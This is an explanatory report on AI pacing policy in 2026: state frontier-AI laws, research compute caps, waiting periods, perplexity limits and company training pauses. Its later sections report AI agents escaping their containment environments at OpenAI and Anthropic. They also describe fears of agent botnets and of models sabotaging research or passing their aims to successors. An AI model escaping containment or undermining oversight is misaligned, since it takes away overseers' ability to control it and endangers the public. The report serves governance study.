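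Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She thought it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. It replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the largest penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also removed the clause on distilled models and the ban on risky releases.

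The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, so the state cannot use it to judge the model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the requirement covers.

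The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration has opened, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026 Illinois passed a similar law, due to take effect the same day, and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge any that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

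### A federal test without compute

Trump's own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, contains no compute figure. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cybersecurity capability to decide which models to cover. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

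Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers as unknown. Officials may be using compute privately as a first filter, but the order does not require this.

A capability test would address Newsom's complaint, because it would identify a small model with dangerous skills, but nobody can run it until the model exists.

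The government has also restricted particular models without using a compute threshold. On 12 June it used export controls to remove Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from public access, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". That seems right for releases, at least while companies expect to be treated as Anthropic was, but these steps did not limit training.

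| Measure | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Other test | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological data; 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Reports to the Commerce Department | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP; 10^23 as a guide to which models are general-purpose | Notice, testing and risk reduction; documentation at the lower line | Commission can designate other models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
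| SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP | Safety plan before training; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published reports; incident reports | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Much as SB 53, plus registration for large developers | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
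| Executive Order 14409 | None | Voluntary government access before release | Classified cybersecurity test | In force; framework unpublished |

### One model under each law

Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. The EU therefore presumes that it carries systemic risk. Because Meta released the model in July 2024, it must comply by August 2027 unless it persuades the Commission that the model is now too far behind the frontier to pose systemic risk.

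In the United States, the same model triggers almost no duties. It used 38% of the compute that would have required a report under Biden's order. Meta trained it on up to 16,000 H100s, about a sixth of the order's cluster threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered it under either its compute test or its cost test. The run would have cost roughly $47 million at the rental price used earlier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover it either. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to developers already over the compute threshold.

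If Meta had trained the model on 42 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, the run would have used just over 10^26 FLOP. If Meta released that model today, California would require a published risk framework, a report on the model and prompt notice of serious incidents, and New York would require much the same from January. It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have applied, because the run would cost about $125 million at Meta's measured speed but only about $70 million on Heim and Koessler's more optimistic figures, which is below the bill's cost threshold. Any of these laws would have allowed the run, though SB 1047 might have required Meta to write the safety plan first.

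### What a legislator has to choose

A single compute threshold is easy to understand but treats a protein model and a chatbot alike. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold for biology models, and the EU uses two tiers. California and New York each use one compute threshold and assign the heavier duties based on a developer's revenue.

As chips get cheaper, a fixed FLOP threshold covers more developers, while a fixed cost threshold exempts larger training runs. If the price of compute halves, $100 million buys twice as many FLOP. A bill like SB 1047, which covers only models that exceed both thresholds, therefore exempts larger runs once the cost threshold becomes the harder one to exceed. The strongest exempt model would then improve through both additional compute and better algorithms. Cost is also awkward to check, because it depends on rental prices and on how efficiently the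 developer uses its chips.

Revenue is much simpler, since a company knows last year's figure before it starts training, but it is a poor guide to what the company is building. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence started in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company like that could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP and be subject only to California's lighter duties.

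A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues against tying rules to models at all. It points out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend partly on the compute used to run them. It also warns that compute criteria may go out of date quickly, and that regulators may find it hard to update them even when they have the power to do so.

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department the power to change the compute threshold, and the AI Act gives it to the Commission. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the figure from 2027. The state's later law, SB 53, leaves the decision to the legislature, with the Department of Technology recommending changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify this.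 Both considerations favour compute over a test of capability. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by itself, but it too can only recommend changes to the threshold, in annual reports that begin in 2028.

That may be too slow. The state laws use the same 10^26 FLOP figure as Biden's October 2023 order. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, a model trained just below that threshold in late 2026 could match one that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023.

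## Proposals to limit research, model use or capability

A cap on training runs limits the compute used to train any one model, but researchers could keep developing better methods while the cap was in place. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang". Once companies could train large models again, they would apply all the accumulated improvements at once, and another country could steal those improvements in the meantime.

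In the second half of 2026, the AI Futures Project (a non-profit that forecasts AI development and argues for slowing it), Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state senator all proposed limits on research, model use or capability rather than on the size of a training run. Under an older idea, from 2023, companies could train whatever they like until a test reveals a danger.

### Stopping when a test finds a danger

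*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the policy researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that AI companies test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain kinds of research and development. The other companies would learn of the failure and stop related work too. The companies would then study the dangerous ability, add safeguards, and resume work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

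If every company stops when one of them finds a danger, that company does not lose ground by admitting it. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange such a stop: public pressure, an agreement among companies, a single auditor who tests every participant's models, or a law. They thought companies would find it particularly hard to avoid breaching competition law.

The scheme still gives companies a reason to test badly, because a laboratory that tests rigorously for dangerous abilities may have to halt its own work, while one that uses easy tests can continue. A single auditor for all companies would remove much of this incentive, provided the companies could not choose which models to hand over.

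Several companies have written their own rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. Each names abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. In its 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, and OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

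A rule based on tests imposes little burden until someone finds a danger, and it applies to small models as well as large ones. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing has its own risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single abilities to a company's total risk. Outside assessors would estimate how likely the company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set the maximum likelihood allowed. This rule would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if that method needed ten times the compute. Lifland and colleagues think this is probably the ideal system, but they admit it depends on subjective judgement, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse.

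The risk limit would also be hard to choose. Their example is 1% a month for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Over a year that compounds to about 11%, roughly the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

AI companies divide their chips between serving customers, training new models and running experiments to test methods. A research compute cap limits the share they can use to make models more capable. It covers training runs, experiments, post-training and AI agents that do research, so a company cannot avoid the cap by moving compute from one of these to another.

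In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues suggested that American companies give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for training better models. If officials needed time to prepare this more flexible rule, the customer share would start at 100%, which amounts to a temporary pause. Officials would then adjust the percentages according to how fast models improved on a broad set of tests.

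Because a company could easily label ordinary research as safety research, Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish all the code and results from that 25%, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to build better models would be giving its discoveries to its rivals, and outsiders would probably notice the misuse. But Chinese companies could read the publications too, and Lifland and colleagues argue for slowing American companies partly because it would leave China with less to copy.

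#### The accounts behind the cap

In November two researchers turned the idea into a procedure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2% goes to customer conversations that the company later uses for training, which makes 66% in all. Under their plan this would fall to 20%, while 51% would go to serving customers. The company would account for its compute as follows:

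1. It logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, who or what started the job, and the code and data or the model involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing speed), and estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs help to make models more capable. A job that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities research.
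4. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
5. An outside auditor checks the report.

Classifying the jobs is the difficult part. Dean and Larsen say they cannot define capabilities research precisely, but that the exact definition matters little as long as the remaining jobs cannot do much to improve models. This condition is hard to meet, because a tool that helps engineers find faults in a model may also help them build a better one.

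The random sample would catch large abuses more reliably than small ones. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute outside the cap, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 1%, the chance would be 26%. Even when the sample included such a project, a reader would still have to recognise it as mislabelled.

A company might also do its research on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen worry that staff could drift into such practices without anyone deciding to lie. They want the reports to carry legal liability, perhaps as part of a company's financial disclosures, so that chief executives have a strong reason to check them.

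Lifland argues that nearly every other limit needs the same accounts, because the obvious way to break any of them is to do forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see. This argument is convincing for limits on research or model use, but it matters less for a high training cap, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would be hard to hide among other jobs.

A cap on the share of compute used for research does not limit the amount. Going from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by 70%, but a company that then more than triples its total compute can do as much research as before. If its total compute grew fourfold a year, the rate at which training compute has grown since 2010, this would take about ten months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the amount of research compute directly.

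### Making new models wait

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

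Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and that democratic governments and companies agree on common standards and limits, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a possible law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

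The speed limit would make a company that had trained a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's reasoning. AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code for filtering data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, with no human understanding any of it. Amodei considers this extreme dangerous and wants a principled way to draw a line between it and the long-standing uses.

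A wait does this by limiting how quickly the cycle can repeat. Even if AI became so good at research that each model could design and train its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted for itself as an experiment would allow 26. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August would allow one or two. They also wanted the delay to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

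Today a wait would slow companies much less, because people still do a lot of the work and can use older models for help. Lifland estimates that Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A research compute cap would take effect immediately, so the AI Futures Project would like to use both.

If the rule requires a wait only before using models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release a large improvement as a series of small ones and argue that none was significant. If the rule requires a wait after every change, a company that keeps updating its model could never use the newest version, but it could freeze a copy every few weeks and use each copy once its wait ended.

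Auditors would need to know when the company last changed each model and which internal jobs used it. They would also have to watch the company's customers, because a start-up could rent a new model on the day of its release, use it to discover a better training method and sell the method back to the developer. Employees who run a new model to check its safety will also see ideas in its output, even if the rule forbids using them.

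### A ceiling on capability

Pachocki proposed setting a limit on AI capability and not crossing it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. This requires a measure of capability that competing companies can share. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he suggested perplexity. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

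Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose that a passage continues with four tokens, and that the model had given these tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, they come to 1/256. The fourth root of 1/256 is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For n tokens:

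perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which developers already track in training. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss from 2 to about 1.78 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 5.9. Better methods that achieved the same loss without extra compute would reduce perplexity by the same amount. A perplexity limit therefore would not need the constant revision that a FLOP threshold needs to keep up with algorithmic progress in pre-training.

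Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

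The first and third objections are related. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for solving problems, such as writing a program that passes its tests. This can make the model far more useful without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit would naturally put its compute into reinforcement learning.

A company could also game the measure by adding a step that flattens the model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%, its perplexity on that word is 1.1. Flattening these figures to 60% and 40% raises the perplexity to 1.7, but a model set to choose the most likely word would still write the same text. An auditor with full access could find this step, but would have to know to look for it.

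Even honest companies would need to agree on how to measure perplexity, because models split text into tokens differently. If a second model split the four-token passage into two longer tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still have to agree on which passages to use, because a model can predict news articles well and computer code poorly.

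It is also unclear how perplexity relates to exceeding human ability. People don't normally predict text one token at a time, so no score obviously marks the human level or a safe distance above it. OpenAI would need other tests to decide where to set each limit.

### California's SB 27

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, using a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to help determine which companies and models these limits cover.

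In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe two limits it would impose from 1 April 2027. The limits would apply to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion in the past year on frontier research, including staff pay. The first would cap the percentage of its compute that a developer could use for this research. The second would require a developer to wait a certain time after last changing the parameters of a model above 10^25 FLOP before using that model to automate frontier research. During the wait, the developer could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

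The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank. A cap of 70% would have no effect on Dean and Larsen's example company, while a cap of 20% would take away most of its research compute.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters, could limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. But Lifland and colleagues point out that independent checks of those reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator could not audit companies itself before then.

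#### Models below the threshold

Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both limits. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will do their AI research with these smaller models instead. They think methods are probably improving so fast that a new model just below the threshold can already beat the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months.

At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, methods would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 in 90 days. A new model trained with just under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore match a 90-day-old model trained with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with a 90-day-old model trained with 10^26 FLOP would still do better to use that model. Even with a nine-month wait, the compute needed for a given capability would have to fall more than twentyfold a year for the smaller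 model to catch up.

Progress may well now be faster than MIRI's figure, since AI does much more of the research. A company might also distil its newest large model into a small one. The small model would avoid the wait unless the law counted the compute used to train the original, as the EU does. Even at threefold progress a year, a model just below the threshold would match today's 10^26 FLOP models in about two years. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. That seems sensible, because a $1 billion spending test would protect small developers without the exemption.

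As drafted, the spending test has the same gap because it counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could try to stay under $1 billion by moving its experiments to smaller models. Lifland and colleagues list other ways around the bill. Each developer could count operations by whichever method makes its research share look smallest, and start-ups could use the newest models for AI research without any wait. For each day of a violation, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too.

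#### Reception and timing

The bill has supporters inside the companies it would restrict. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI welcomed it, while their pseudonymous colleague Roon had doubts about limiting a fraction of compute. Mowshowitz himself endorsed the bill, but would not have done so a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that risk is now worth taking. Another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

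The legislature starts its main work on 4 January, which leaves less than three months to pass SB 27 before the bill's limits are due to begin. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, that would block state rules on AI model development for three years. Amodei opposes such broad restrictions on the states. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

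### What each limit would catch

| Limit | What someone has to measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute cap | FLOP in each training run | Large new models, before training starts | Better methods; AI research by existing models |
| Pause after a failed test | Particular dangerous abilities | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody tests for; harm before or during the test |
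| Research compute cap | The purpose of every job on a company's chips | Experiments, post-training and research by AI agents, as well as training runs | Growth in total compute; mislabelled or outsourced research |
| Waiting period | The age of each model and what the company uses it for | Rapid cycles of AI building better AI | Research by people and older models; large training runs |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts agreed passages of text | Better pre-trained models, however little compute they took | Gains from reinforcement learning; deliberately worsened scores |

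A training cap is the easiest of these to check in advance. A research compute cap covers far more of what makes models better, but auditors would have to understand the purpose of thousands of computing jobs. The two would work well together because the training cap would still prevent the largest runs if auditors misjudged some experiments, and the research cap would reduce the store of unused methods that could cause a sudden jump in capability later.

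A waiting period and a perplexity limit are narrower restrictions. A company could observe a long waiting period and still train a model a hundred times larger than its last, or stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much better at hacking.

### How much delay, and who decides

Lifland says Amodei's second essay is a step in the right direction but does not go far enough. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants AI's benefits, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

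Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

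The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, and neither can point to a test that would settle the question. If another year or two of work on current models is enough, as Amodei hopes, waiting a few months between models might provide much of that time. If it takes decades, none of these limits will be enough on its own, and companies would need something closer to the halt Scher and colleagues propose.

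Karpf objected to Amodei's first essay on the grounds that the industry should not police itself. This objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's proposal, under which the developers would negotiate the limits among themselves, using a measure suggested by one of them. They would presumably also have a large say in whether their safeguards were good enough to move to the next level. Amodei's waiting period would at least be law, and a government agency could extend it. SB 27 goes further by giving a state office power over the pace of research, although that office would at first depend on figures the companies compiled. Lifland accepts that governments will make contested and sometimes bad decisions, but trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

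The companies also have to agree on what pacing means. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean delaying the date at which AI reaches a given capability. For Amodei, it means that companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and that outside evaluators confirm this. A company that finished its safety work in a week would be pacing by Amodei's definition even if it had delayed nothing. Altman went through three different proposals with OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that the company would face a "reality check" on how hard it would be to get every leading developer to accept the same proposal.

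## What companies and governments did after calls to stop

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped or delayed some of their own training, but no government had ordered any company to stop. These cases show how long each stop lasted and who could have enforced it. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because a company usually has several reasons for stopping and publicly gives the one that sounds best.

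### Two precedents from biology

People who want a pause in AI often cite the halt on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and 1975. It began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, who planned in 1971 to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

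Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories kept to it. The halt ended after seven months at the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, where biologists agreed to resume most of the work in sealed laboratories and with weakened bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biology, turned that agreement into guidelines in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

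The 1974 letter had two advantages over the one from March 2023. Biologists could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list, whereas AI developers could not tell in advance whether a model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". Its signatories also included the people with the most to lose by stopping, among them Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique the year before. Commercial stakes were still small but soon grew. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

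The American pause on gain-of-function research was more strongly enforced but had much less agreement. The term here means experiments that make a virus more dangerous or better at spreading. In 2011, two research groups, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

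In the summer of 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories, a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had weighed the risks. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them.

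The government could enforce this pause because it funded the research, but it could only ask laboratories with other funding to join. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe when the NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after three years and two months. The NIH lifted it once officials had a new procedure for reviewing risky proposals case by case before funding them.

Neither method of enforcement would work well on AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so it has little need for research grants. A regulator who wanted as much influence over AI companies as the NIH had over virologists would have to control something else the companies need, most obviously advanced chips. Dangerous work is also harder to separate from the rest than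 it was in virology, where researchers could give up a few experiments and carry on with their field. A training run that makes a model better at hacking usually makes it better at ordinary programming too.

### After the March 2023 letter

No leading company announced the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for, but OpenAI may have come close to observing it. In April 2023 Altman said the company was not training GPT-5, though he also complained that the institute's letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. In May he told a Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months. By November he said that work on GPT-5 had begun, and OpenAI released it in August 2025.

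If those statements were accurate, OpenAI trained no successor to GPT-4 for roughly the period the institute had in mind. But Altman never said that the letter was the reason. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it and was busy turning it into products. It kept improving GPT-4 and released a faster, cheaper version that November. An outsider could not have told whether OpenAI was pausing or following its existing plans, and the same problem arises with any request that happens to match what a company already plans to do.

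Google continued to develop frontier models. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Google released it in December.

Elon Musk signed the letter and also founded a competitor to the companies it addressed. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, announced the company in July, and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. The pause would not have applied to xAI until it caught up with GPT-4, so he did not quite breach what he had signed. But his actions do fit the suspicion that some signatories mainly wanted to hold back the leading companies.

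Governments took several steps on AI in the months after the letter, but the timing is weak evidence that the letter caused them. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the letter, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It acted under privacy law after a leak of users' data and had no say over training. It lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and 28 countries and the European Union met in November at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety.

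The institute's letter probably helped put the subject on the agenda, but none of the measures officials took stopped a training run. The clearest evidence of its influence is an open letter of April 2023 from twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the AI Act. They cited the institute's letter, parts of which they thought alarmist, and asked for a summit of world leaders. But officials had plenty of reason to act without the letter, because ChatGPT had reached a huge audience within weeks of its release in late 2022 and the EU had been working on the AI Act since 2021.

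### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

AI companies first announced pauses three years later. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the late summer of 2026, both times after its own agents got out of the environments meant to contain them.

The first pause became public in stages. In late July Altman said the breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). On 7 August the company slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which cites the breach and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk.

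OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that some of that work had restarted by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

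This was far less than the 2023 letter had asked for. OpenAI stopped alone, for two weeks, and decided for itself when it was safe to restart. It was partly following its own Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards for any model with critical abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met that threshold and described the protections it would add for release. But a company can change its own rules, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework in August.

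Commenters quoted by 刘 doubted the official explanation and wondered whether the pause was marketing, or a respectable way to account for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in three months. It was also under political pressure, as the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) mentions a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders.

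However, OpenAI accepted new monitoring that it estimated would add about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. The monitoring was designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The other motives may still have played a part, but a company that only wanted an excuse could have found a less burdensome one.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This pause is harder to explain as cover for a disappointing training run, because such a run would give the company no reason to stop testing and using models it already had. The newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI also abandoned the run in which the incident happened and planned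 to begin a new one, which would fit either account.

Customers hardly noticed the pause because ChatGPT and the models that OpenAI rents to other businesses kept running. On 29 September, with the pause still in force, the company held its annual developer conference and launched a new personal assistant among other products (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI therefore lost research time but little immediate revenue during its eleven days without frontier training. According to the company's November account, frontier training resumed without live internet access. The company has said it may pause again.

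### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic responded partly in the same way to its own incidents that summer. After finding three cases in which its models had broken out during security tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

Anthropic made its main announcement on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its models better against theft and to improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company's experimental 14-day waiting period would apply to each model that "advances the frontier". Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company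 had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay. That makes the delay unusual among the stops of 2026, although it followed months of incidents at several companies. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland expects it to hold back dangerous capabilities very little, because it applies to the start of one training run and research continues in the meantime. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company can delay one run and still progress faster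 than it did in 2025.

The decision also had advantages for Anthropic. Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington and demands for restrictions were growing, so it was a good time for a company to show legislators rules it could accept. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, ABC News reported, although a stock that had been trading for only eleven days could have risen for many reasons.

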